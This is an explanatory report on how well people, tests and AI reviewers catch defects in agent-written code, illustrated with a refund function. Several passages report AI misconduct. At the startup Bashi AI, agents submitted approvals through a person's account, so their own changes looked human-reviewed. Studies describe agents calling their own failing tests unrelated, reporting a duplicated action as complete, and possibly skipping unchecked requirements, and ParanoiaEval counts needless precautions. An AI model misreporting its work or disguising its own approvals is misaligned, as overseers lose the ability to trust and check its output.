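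Both numbers depend on how Sonar grouped the answers. The 96% includes everyone who did not "completely agree" that they trust AI code to be functionally correct, even those who somewhat agreed. The 48% completely agreed that they always check, and another 27% somewhat agreed. Sonar (2026) reported this in a press release as "Only 48% Verify It", although someone who checks nearly every change could well have chosen "somewhat agree". Still, about half of the respondents did not completely agree that they always check, and people tend to overstate good habits in surveys.

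This may be because checking is hard work. In the same survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. 38% of respondents said reviewing AI-generated code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it took less.

A person who did not write the code may also understand it less well. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomized trial for Anthropic. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them, and then took a quiz. Those randomly assigned to use an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though reports usually describe it as a score 17% lower.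 The AI group was slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious engineers may have been the ones who asked questions. Other trials have had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later scores on a test without AI. There too, people who asked for explanations gained the most.

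The Anthropic trial tested people writing code with an unfamiliar library, so it can't show how well an experienced reviewer understands a colleague's pull request. It applies more directly to a developer who asks an agent to add partial refunds, sees that the refund button works and submits the change. That developer may know little more about the refund calculation than someone seeing it for the first time.

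### Approvals at Bashi AI

Manji's study of Bashi AI matches GitHub's records with saved transcripts of agent sessions, which gives a fuller picture of how approvals came about than public records can. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main version needed approval from an account other than the author's. By 16 October, 263 pull requests had merged under this rule, excluding automatic updates of outside software, and all had this approval.

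For 71 of the 263 changes, the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's GitHub account. In 57 of the 71, the code also showed signs of an agent's work, yet on GitHub these 57 looked as though one person had checked another's work. Manji made some of the decisions and left others to the agents but kept no record of which, so a person may have looked at some of the 71 changes. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

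The other 192 merges each had an approval from one of the company's two engineers, whom Manji surveyed on 18 October. On a scale from 1 to 5, one engineer gave a 3 and the other a 4 to the statement that they read and understood every changed line. The engineer who gave a 3 uses review agents, which read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings, edits the draft and decides whether to approve. Manji points out that a person who checks an agent's findings may also miss problems the agent missed.

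Written comments used to be some evidence that a reviewer had studied a change, but if agents draft them, their length shows little about how closely a person read the code. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Soon afterwards, an agent merged seven of the eight into working branches in 58 seconds, most of them before tests of the updated code had started.

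Repeated approvals are another reason not to assume that an approved change was read. GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes, so that someone has to review it again. Between 28 September and 16 October this happened on 84 of 332 pull requests, some of which lost more than one approval. In 29 of the 106 cancellations, the only change was an update from the main branch, and one engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort". In 26 others, someone had added new commits. A reviewer used to approving again without reading could easily miss them.

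GitHub also can't record a conditional approval. On 16 October, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The condition was only in the review text, so GitHub counted both reviews as ordinary approvals, and the pull requests merged without the fix. Google Cloud describes a safer version, in which reviewers on distant teams approve a change on condition that its tests pass, which saves a 12-hour wait. A required check can enforce that condition, but it can't enforce a request to fix a misleading figure unless someone writes a test for it. Without that test, the reviewer has to request changes instead of approving.

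The case covers a single small startup, and the approval rule had applied without exceptions for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents and chose which incidents to record. Manji also manages both engineers who answered the survey, so they may have held back criticism. The counts of approvals and merges are fairly reliable because they come from GitHub's records. The two engineers' accounts give examples of how people review agents' work, but they don't show how common each habit is.

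Even so, both engineers answered similarly when Manji asked when their reviews had made a difference. One had run an agent's test five times and seen it fail three times, although CI had passed. This engineer found reviews useful when they checked a claim against real data, but of little value when they repeated what CI already showed. The other said review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff, such as boundary values (inputs at the edge of what the software should allow).

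For the refund change, the boundary is the $50 that the customer can still get back. A reviewer who knows this limit can try refunds of $50 and $51, see both succeed, and find the mistake without reading any code.

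## Business rules, exceptional states and edge cases that agents get wrong

An agent asked to add partial refunds to the shop might write this:

```
function refund(order, amount):
    if amount > order.amount_paid:
        return "refused"
    repeat up to 3 times:
        try:
            payments.send(order.payment_id, amount)
            save_refund(order, amount)
            return "refunded"
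        on any error:
            wait 2 seconds
    return "refund in progress"
```

The function refuses any refund larger than the customer's payment, tries again when something goes wrong, and records a refund only after sending the money. The agent also writes a test for an $80 order:

```
test partial refund:
    order = new_order(amount_paid = 80)
    check that refund(order, 30) returns "refunded"
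    check that saved_refunds(order) equals 30
    check that refund(order, 81) returns "refused"
```

The code passes all three checks and looks careful. It can still overpay a customer because it breaks a business rule, mishandles an exceptional state (a condition outside normal operation, such as a timeout or a repeated message) and fails in edge cases (valid but unusual inputs, or inputs at the limit of the allowed range).

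### Business rules

The function compares each refund with the whole payment and ignores earlier refunds. If a customer has already received $30 back on an $80 order, a $60 refund still passes because 60 is less than 80, and the customer receives $90 in total. The check that refuses $81 makes the mistake harder to spot, since anyone skimming the code sees a limit and a test for it.

An agent could make this mistake even after reading the whole repository. Suppose the shop used to offer only full refunds and marked each order as refunded afterwards. Nobody could refund an order twice, so total refunds never exceeded the payment and no programmer had to write that limit into the code. Partial refunds allow several refunds on one order, so the code now needs an explicit limit. The limit might also exist only in an accounting service with its own repository, which the agent never opens.

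The closest test of this explanation comes from Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 move 12 features of a shopping mall management system from Visual Basic 6, a discontinued language, to C#. The agent had the old code in its working folder and did each feature in one session without human feedback. Alves, who maintains the old system, had listed 160 rules in it, and the agent kept 110 of them (69%). It kept more than 80% of the rules in the simple and medium-complexity features, but only 42% in the two most complex ones.

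The location of the rules in the code also mattered. In three of the four medium features, most rules were grouped in well-organised parts of the code, and the agent kept 92% to 95% of them. In the fourth, the original programmers had scattered rules across the code for the screens, and the agent kept half. Four features are too few to rule out other causes, but the rules missing from the simple features fit the same pattern. They included a filter inside a database query and a restriction that depended on a setting loaded at startup.

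When the agent implemented a rule, it rarely got it wrong. Alves and colleagues checked 331 rules and database operations, and 100 did not match the old system. Six of these were implemented incorrectly, and the other 94 were missing, which left no faulty line for a reviewer to find. In one case, the old system emailed the approvers of a purchase request and held the request until they agreed, while the new version saved the request and never contacted anyone.

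The agent had the old code, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar problem with a coding agent that created orders and invoices in business software. The agent handled simple tasks almost as well as a person, but on complex tasks it sometimes dropped a rule before it started working out a solution.

Vague requests cause further mistakes. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) gave six models loosely described projects and a simulated user to question, and the best model reached an overall rate of 38.2%. That figure doesn't separate requirements the model never discovered from those it implemented badly. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden constraints than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower, so finding a rule and implementing it correctly seem to be partly separate skills.

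Running an agent several times doesn't necessarily expose a misunderstanding. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a task in Astropy, an astronomy library, where the fix was to remove an automatic conversion. Claude interpreted the task as keeping the conversion and adding a warning, and it submitted an incorrect solution in all five runs. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed all five times. If ten agents wrote the refund function and all left out the limit, their agreement would look like evidence that the code was correct.

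### Exceptional states

Suppose a customer returns a $30 item. The payment provider (the company that moves the money) sends the refund, but its reply gets lost. The function treats the missing reply as a failure, waits two seconds and requests another $30 refund. If the second reply arrives, the customer has $60 and the shop's records show one $30 refund. If the replies to all three attempts are lost, the customer has $90, the shop's records show no refund, and the function returns "refund in progress".

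This can happen without any network fault. If the provider pays while the shop's database is briefly unavailable, the line that records the refund fails and the loop sends the money again. A correct refund limit wouldn't prevent this, because it would be checked against the same incomplete records. Some payment providers refuse to refund more than the original payment, but $60 on an $80 order is below that limit.

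The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label the shop attaches to each refund. If the same key arrives twice, the provider returns the original result and doesn't pay again. But *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that providers keep keys only for a limited time. If a provider keeps them for 24 hours and the shop retries Friday evening's failed refunds on Monday morning, the customer gets refunded twice. The retry schedule and the key's lifetime are usually set in different places, and neither looks wrong by itself.

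Checking whether the first attempt worked doesn't always prevent duplicates either. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents that took actions such as publishing posts. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout when publishing an announcement, checked the list of recent posts, and published again. The first attempt then went through late, leaving two posts, and the agent reported the task as complete. In another run, it attached an idempotency key from the start, and its retry did no harm. GPT-6 Astra avoided a duplicate in a run with the same kind of delay. These single runs don't show how often each model fails, and they concern the agents' own actions, not code they wrote. But refund code that checks for an earlier payment before retrying has the same weakness, because the earlier payment can go through after the check.

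Agents may make mistakes like these because failures are rare in the code models learn from. A typical example shows a request that succeeds. This is conjecture, and testing it would mean training similar models on different examples and comparing the code they write.

Another explanation is that failures are hard to produce in a test environment. To test the lost reply, someone has to build a fake payment provider that pays and then sends no reply. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) gives this some support. Across 4,882 agent pull requests in Java and Python, tests most consistently missed error-handling code, with miss rates as high as 86% in Java and 81% in Python. These figures have no human comparison, so they don't show whether agents test error handling less than people do.

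The refund function also has an "on any error" handler that responds the same way to a lost reply, an unavailable database and a wrong account number. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) used an automatic scanner to check 955 files attributed to agents, and 955 human files of similar size in the same languages, for code that hides failures. The scanner flagged 263 cases of suppressed or badly handled errors in the agents' files, 42% more than the 185 in the human files.

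The same data provide little evidence that agents overuse default values. The scanner flagged scattered fallbacks 33 times in agents' files and 35 times in human ones, and ambiguous return values 30 and 32 times, respectively. An earlier comparison of 300 agent files and 300 human files found a smaller overall gap in serious findings, and almost none in Python. Parris designed the scanner to find these patterns and notes that not every flagged line is a defect. The agents' files came from AIDev, the public dataset behind several of the review studies, so the results are weak evidence about later models.

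A hidden failure can disable the checks that should reveal it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a system whose audit counted checks that failed but ignored checks that crashed, so it reported that every rule held even while many checks were crashing. In the same system, 67 other checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. This case shows how the problem can happen, but not that agents cause it more often. In the shop, a nightly check of total refunds could crash on every order with a missing record and still report no overpayments.

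Logs, the messages a program records as it runs, would help an engineer trace the duplicate payment. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) found in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* that agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4% of 81 repositories, but added more logging when they did change it. Agents failed to follow 67% of requests to add or improve logging, and people made 72.5% of the later repairs to logging in agents' code.

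Agents also take needless precautions, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their mistakes. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, such as whether two processes can write to a file at the same time. When that fact made a precaution unnecessary, agents still took one in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and the tool it ran in. Models that completed more tasks did not reliably take fewer needless precautions. Telling an agent to write more defensive code could therefore add more error handlers but not the one that the refund function needs.

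### Edge cases

Suppose an engineer notices the missing limit and changes the first line of the function:

```
    if amount > order.amount_paid - saved_refunds(order):
```

The customer has already received a $30 refund. Two support workers then each send a $50 refund for the order at the same moment. Both runs of the function read $30 in earlier refunds, calculate that $50 is still available, and issue the refund, so the customer receives $130 in total. A test that sends one request after another would never reveal this, because the first refund would always be recorded before the second request ran.

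Rounding can break the limit too. Suppose the shop sells a set of three identical items for $80 and lets customers return them separately. If it rounds each refund to the nearest cent, $26.67, three returns add up to $80.01. With the corrected limit, the function rejects the third refund because only $26.66 is left after the first two. A test that uses $80 and $30 misses this because it never produces a fraction of a cent.

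These faults appear only with particular amounts or timing, and a short request for partial refunds includes neither. So it is plausible that agents miss them for the same reason they miss unwritten rules, though the evidence on edge cases is mixed.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, found that agents can write programs that handle unusual inputs well. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten standard Linux programs, then fed random inputs to these and to the latest human-written versions. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang, for example in an endless loop.

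The conditions were much better than in the refund task. The programs have detailed manuals, which agents turned into a checklist and a set of tests before they wrote any code. Whenever a manual was unclear, a person decided what the program should do. The models may also have seen the original programs in training. Random-input testing mainly finds crashes and hangs, so it would not detect that a customer had received $80.01, because the program would run normally.

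### Passing the visible tests

A more general explanation is that training teaches agents to satisfy the requirements that people notice or tests check. Parris suggests that people who rate a model's code penalize a crash more heavily than a wrong result, so training favours code that keeps running. *TestJack* (2026) suggests that an agent may recognize an unstated requirement and skip it, because test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour the tests don't cover. The tools around the model may also contribute by instructing it to make as few changes as possible.

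Both suggestions are conjecture, because Parris counted patterns in finished code, which can't show how the models came to write it. Parris proposes comparing a model before and after training on human feedback. If the trained version's code hid more errors on the same tasks, that would be direct evidence that the feedback training contributed. If the model had only learned to do this from badly written examples, code from both versions would hide errors.

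Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models sequences of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation with the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests checked the result. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for that request, close to the 8.6% for all submissions.

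*FeatureArc* (2026), which also has agents build on their own earlier work, found that agents stop when their own tests pass. After a failed stage, they did not notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. Even when a stage ended with a failing test, the agent usually described the failure as unrelated or pre-existing (321 of 367 stages).

Agents treat passing their own tests as a sign that the work is finished, whether or not they learned to from training rewards. A person who forgot a refund limit would probably also leave it out of the tests.

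### Whether people make the same mistakes

People make these mistakes too. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) cites several studies of failures in cloud systems, where recurring causes include missing timeouts, retries that make an overload worse and unreported errors. An experienced engineer could have written the retry loop in the refund function, so the important question is whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do.

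The most detailed comparison by error type is CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), which covers 470 open-source pull requests. It found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the 320 that AI helped write and 6.45 in the other 150. Logic and correctness errors, which include mistakes in business rules, were 75% more common in the AI group. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common, as were mistakes in concurrency (work that happens at the same time) and dependencies. No type of issue appeared only in the AI group.

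The AI group had 75% more logic errors, but it also had 68% more issues of all kinds, including formatting and naming problems. The results for error handling and concurrency stand out a little more. CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request, not per line. If the AI pull requests were larger, they would have contained more issues even with code of the same quality.

The labels are uncertain too. CodeRabbit looked for signs that AI had helped to write a pull request and assumed that people had written the other 150. If some of those were also AI-written, the true gap could be larger than measured. CodeRabbit benefits from a large gap because it sells an AI review tool, which its report recommends as a remedy.

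Kodus, another seller of AI review, reports a similar difference. In its *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), AI-written pull requests drew 1.6 times as many review findings as human ones and broke the team's own rules 2.1 times as often. The second number is more relevant here because an agent is likely to lack local knowledge such as a team's own rules, though those rules may cover naming as well as business matters such as refunds.

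Neither company counted confirmed defects. Developers acted on only a third of the suggestions in Kodus's data, and on 34.5% of those about bugs. Some of the rest may have been correct but not worth the effort, and some may have been wrong. If a review tool flags the way AI writes code more often, it will report a gap even where the programs work equally well.

Other evidence suggests a smaller gap or none. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found no excess of bugs in agents' changes. It looked only at merged code, whereas the companies counted objections to pull requests, so reviewers may have caught some of the agents' extra bugs before merging. Parris's data also partly conflict with CodeRabbit's. The scanner flagged poorly supervised background tasks, one source of timing errors, more often in human files (96 cases) than in agents' files (80).

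Together, the studies suggest that agents' code from 2025 had moderately more error-handling faults than human code. They are less clear about business rules, where a fair comparison is hardest. Alves and colleagues did not ask a programmer to migrate the same 12 features. A newcomer working from the old code alone might also have missed rules hidden in its screens, though an employee of the shop could have asked the accountant about them.

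### Newer models and longer projects

A mistake may also appear long after the first version of the code, when another change breaks a rule that used to hold, which programmers call a regression. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures regressions with a benchmark from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba of 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task starts from an old version of a project and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits further on. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent turns failing tests into at most five requirements and another changes the code.

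Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test. Only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. The measure is demanding because a single regression in any round counts. A model that broke something in 7% of rounds would complete 20 rounds without a regression only 23% of the time.

The benchmark also makes regressions more likely than in ordinary use because its instructions forbid the programming agent to run tests, which agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study nearly always did. The results therefore show how well a model can predict the effects of a change from reading the code. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and those released in 2026 made especially large gains.

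Cuadron and Gupta's results are more recent, and their agents could run tests. On average, the ten models finished 51% of the sequences with every hidden test passing. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, finished 39%, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, finished 67%. OpenAI's improvement was smaller, from 45% with GPT-5.6-sol to 53% with GPT-6 Astra.

An AI model labelled the failures by cause, which makes it possible to estimate where Claude improved most:

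| Failures over the same 280 sequences | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke behaviour that already worked | about 155 | about 73 |
| Left out part of the request | about 148 | about 21 |
| Used the wrong logic | about 64 | about 21 |
| All failures, including other causes | 706 | 235 |

Omissions fell by about 86%, but regressions fell by only about half. The labels are rough, since two AI judges agreed on only 55% of failures in an earlier check. Even so, the change is large enough to suggest that newer models are much better at building everything a request mentions, but have improved less at preserving existing behavior that it doesn't mention.

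Most of the regressions across the ten models broke something that the same model had built earlier in the sequence. In one sequence, GPT-5.6 saw in the project's history that a feature was new, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned it. The same model had added that feature 

in an earlier request, and two of that request's tests then failed. An agent could remove the shop's refund limit in the same way if nothing in the code explained why it was there.

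*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also found that small, unintended changes in behaviour were the clearest sign in agents' code that later work would fail more often. Cuadron and Gupta add that once hidden tests had confirmed that agents' code worked, it was nearly as good a starting point as human code, with an average difference of one percentage point in the success rate of the next request.

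These benchmarks can't show how close the newest models are to human developers, because no developers attempted the same sequences under the same conditions, and the original developers' code passes every test by design. The scores also measure how well models handle stated requirements more than unwritten ones, because Cuadron and Gupta had AI models revise each request until it covered what the hidden tests checked.

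Some gaps still remained. A second AI judge concluded that in 795 of the 4,787 failures, the hidden test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. In a benchmark, that is a flaw in the test. The shop's refund limit is also stricter than the request for partial refunds, but if an agent misses that limit, the customer keeps the extra money.

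## What automated tests and AI reviewers miss

Trying a $51 refund exposes the missing limit, but somebody has to think of trying it. Many teams now leave that to automated tests and AI reviewers. The number of mistakes that reach customers depends on how many changes go in, how often the tests and the reviewers each miss a mistake, and whether they miss the same ones.

### Calculating escaped defects

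The average number of escaped defects per day is

E = N × d × m

where N is the number of changes per day, d is the number of defects per change, and m is the share of defects that every filter misses. For two filters, A and B,

m = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

The second factor is the conditional probability that B misses a defect given that A has missed it. Suppose the shop's tests and its AI reviewer each miss 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, the conditional probability is also 30%, and 9% of defects get past both. If the reviewer misses exactly the defects that the tests miss, the conditional probability is 100%, and 30% of defects get past both, the same as with the tests alone.

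With 0.1 defects per change and a 9% miss rate, a team that makes 10 changes a day lets through 0.09 defects a day, or about one every 11 days. At 40 changes a day, it lets through 0.36, or about one every three days, although the code and the checks are as good as before. To get back to 0.09 a day, each of the two filters would have to halve its miss rate from 30% to 15%. If both filters miss the same defects, each rate would have to fall to 2.25%.

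*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the bugs that people miss overlap with those that an AI reviewer misses. Its data set contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed. A human reviewer caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and somebody found it later in the other half. Counting only its top five findings, the best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed.

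Human reviewers missed half of the bugs, and about 18% got past both them and the AI. If the misses were independent, about 14% would have, so the overlap lets through about a quarter more bugs. The benchmark was designed to have equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers caught and missed, although the projects' histories contained similar numbers of each. The data leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. AI reviewers probably miss those even more often, so the real overlap may be larger.

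### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

Misses overlap most when the same agent writes the code and the tests. Suppose the agent that wrote the refund function adds a test for two refunds on one order:

```
test two partial refunds:
    order = new_order(amount_paid = 80)
    refund(order, 30)
    refund(order, 60)
    check that saved_refunds(order) equals 90
```

The agent took the test's expected total from its own code, which ignores earlier refunds. The test therefore passes even though a customer can get back $10 more than they paid. Under the shop's rule, the function should refuse the second refund and leave the total at $30.

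A test like this can still catch slips, where the code does something the agent didn't intend. For example, if the function saved the first refund twice, the total would be $120 and the test would fail. But if the agent misunderstood the rule, the test is based on the same misunderstanding. It is then certain to miss the mistake, and so are 50 more tests of this kind.

In Cuadron and Gupta's study, submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall. That comparison leaves out mistakes that agents caught in testing and fixed before submitting, so testing may have helped more than these results suggest.

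A second agent could write the tests from the request alone, so it wouldn't copy the first agent's calculation. But if the request doesn't mention the refund limit, neither agent has that information.

### Tests that pass without checking much

Some tests run the code but hardly check the result. For example, a test might check only that `refund(order, 60)` returns some text. It would pass whether the customer received $60 or $600.

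Weak tests like this can still produce high line coverage, the share of code lines that run during testing. Three tests can run every line of the refund function: one for a normal refund, one for a refund that is too large, and one in which every payment attempt fails. If they check only that the function returns some text, an engineer could delete the line that records refunds and all three would still pass. Line coverage can identify code that the tests never ran, but it can't show whether they would catch a wrong result.

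Simulated services can hide mistakes too. Tests shouldn't move real money, so programmers replace the payment provider with a stand-in. If the stand-in always pays and replies, the retry code never runs. A stand-in that sometimes fails without paying can be even more misleading, because the retry code runs and appears to work. The function tries again, the second attempt pays $30, and the test finds the correct total. But the function would pay twice if the provider sent the money and its reply got lost.

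Other tests pass by luck. Suppose a test sends two $50 refunds at once, but they overlap closely enough to expose the fault in only one run out of five. Many pipelines rerun a failed test automatically, because failures often come from a slow network or a busy machine. If the pipeline allows three attempts and accepts any pass, the faulty code gets through 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). After CI had passed, an engineer at Bashi AI ran an agent's test five times, and it failed three times. At that failure rate, a pipeline with three attempts would pass the test 78% of the time.

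Agents can also edit or delete tests without being dishonest. When the shop offered only full refunds, it may have had a test checking that a second refund on the same order fails. Partial refunds make that test out of date, so the agent has a good reason to remove it. But it was also the only test that checked whether customers could get back more than they paid. A reviewer who sees the deletion in the diff would probably find it reasonable.

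Security scanners can also pass a repair that doesn't make the code secure. For example, a model might delete a call to MD5, an outdated method of protecting stored passwords, and then store the passwords as plain text. A scanner that looks for MD5 would find nothing wrong. If the shop had a scanner rule against comparing a refund only with the original payment, an agent could satisfy it by deleting the comparison, which would remove the function's only limit. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) asked AI models to repair insecure code and counted a repair as successful only if it removed the insecure pattern and added the correct secure one. The models succeeded 77% of the time.

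### How often passing code is good enough

Benchmarks for coding agents let researchers compare test results with a more careful judgement. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects and uses hidden tests to decide whether an agent has solved each one. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports on reviews of agents' solutions by maintainers (the people responsible for a project's code).

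Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the hidden tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, and METR used that figure as the baseline because it shows how much maintainers' judgements vary. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes.

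Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, so the rejected half didn't necessarily all contain bugs. Verbose code that ignores a project's conventions, for example, can still work correctly. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

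The tests rarely rejected a valid change. Maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 tasks and found only one task where this had happened. On this benchmark, a failed test was strong evidence of a problem, but a pass was much weaker evidence that the change was ready to merge.

Some tests in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, are too strict and others are too lenient. Its 731 public tasks are longer and more realistic, and the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the task didn't mention. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. This second problem was the one software engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, while a separate review assisted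 by AI agents put the share at 4.1%.

The true share could be higher, because the engineers examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. OpenAI explains that the tests come from real pull requests, where they were meant to check one particular change. The shop's tests have the same limitation. An engineer who wrote a test for full refunds had no reason to check what happens after a partial refund.

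### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer reads a pull request and comments on possible problems. Anthropic's system, Code Review, starts a team of agents when a pull request opens. The work has three steps:

1. Several agents look for bugs in parallel.
2. Agents check the suspected bugs and discard false alarms.
3. The system ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts an overview, with comments on the lines concerned.

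Large or complex changes get more agents, and a review costs $15 to $25 on average.

For the refund change, an agent in the first step might notice that the function ignores earlier refunds. In the second step, another agent decides whether this is a bug, and it could reasonably dismiss the finding as speculation if nothing in the repository mentions a limit on total refunds. The step that removes false alarms can also remove correct warnings about unwritten rules.

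Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That second figure measures precision, the share of findings that are correct, but the filter formula depends on recall, the share of bugs that the reviewer finds.

A reviewer can have high precision and low recall. Suppose 100 pull requests contain 50 bugs and an AI reviewer reports 20 of them with no false alarms. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 40%, and 30 bugs remain. Anthropic counts findings and comments, so its figures don't show how many bugs its system missed. The system's precision may also be lower than it looks, because an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it as incorrect.

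Anthropic's system may miss more problems in large changes. It averaged 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines, which is fewer than 0.75 per 100 lines, compared with 0.5 findings on changes of under 50 lines, which is more than one per 100. Large changes may also contain more repetitive edits, which could explain some of the difference. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were less likely to catch a bug in a larger change.

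### Cloudflare's reviewer and its overrides

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a similar system at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Up to seven AI reviewers each look for one kind of problem, such as security flaws or slow code. A coordinator then merges duplicates, drops findings that seem speculative, and decides whether to approve the change. It reads the source code when it is unsure. A single warning normally doesn't prevent approval, but a critical finding blocks the merge.

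Cloudflare's system deliberately reports little, averaging 1.2 findings per review. Cloudflare found that much of the benefit came from telling the reviewers what to ignore. For example, it tells the security reviewer to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. This saves engineers from reading many useless warnings. But if a reviewer applied the same instruction to ordinary bugs, it could also suppress a warning about two support workers refunding the same order at the same moment.

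A person can force an approval by commenting "break glass". Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare engineers did this 288 times across 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), or about 0.6% of them. This low rate suggests that the system rarely blocked urgent work without good reason.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether engineers agreed with the reviewer. Engineers have little reason to override a system that approves most changes. They can also close a finding by replying "won't fix", which doesn't count as an override. Some overrides may have had nothing to do with a wrong finding, since engineers can also use them to release an urgent repair or get past an outage at the AI provider. And if the reviewer misses a bug and approves the change, there is nothing to override, so the count doesn't measure recall.

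Cloudflare says its AI reviewers often don't know why engineers designed a system the way they did, can't confirm that every other system still works after a change, and struggle with bugs that depend on timing. The company also gives the reviewers written engineering rules, and says they withhold approval or block the merge when a change breaks a mandatory rule that is in force. The reviewers would no longer have to guess whether refunds have a limit, but only if someone had written the limit down as a rule.

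### How many bugs AI reviewers find

To measure recall, researchers need changes with known bugs. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced known bugs in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then had AI systems review those pull requests. The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time (its precision) but found only 8.1% of the known bugs (its recall).

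Two other studies used different standards. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested whether AI tools raise the same issues as human reviewers, so a tool gets no credit for finding a bug that the human reviewers missed. A study reported by the Berlin University Alliance and presented at a 2026 conference looked only at security vulnerabilities.

| Study | What the AI had to find | Best reported result |
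|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge | 79.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that people found after the merge | 64.2% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Known bugs in Python projects | about 33% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that human reviewers raised | about 40% |
| Berlin University Alliance | Security vulnerabilities | about 63% |

Differences between the models account for part of the spread. In tests by Yang and colleagues, detection rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, released that July. Pereira and colleagues used older or smaller models, such as GPT-5.2, and the simpler of their two setups gave the model only the diff. Yang and colleagues let their reviewers search the whole repository and run code. For both reasons, Yang and colleagues' figures are the better guide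 to what current AI reviewers can do on open-source projects.

These figures also don't show how many findings were false alarms. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and the benchmark checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The others could have been real bugs, trivial remarks or mistakes. The Berlin study found many false alarms, and its models sometimes gave different results when they repeated an analysis.

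AI reviewers often open the right file but miss the bug. Across the six strongest models in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, 95.6% of reviews opened the file with the bug and 80.2% commented on that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. The reviewers mostly read and searched, and only 8% of their steps ran code. Running code can make some bugs easier to find. For example, running two refunds on one order would reveal a missing refund limit more easily than reading the function.

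Of the 33,596 agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues studied, 7,625 (about 23%) had only AI reviewers. At the rates for Claude Opus 5, an AI reviewer working alone would miss about 28% of the bugs in the benchmark, compared with 18% when a person also reviews the change.

### Why a second AI review adds little

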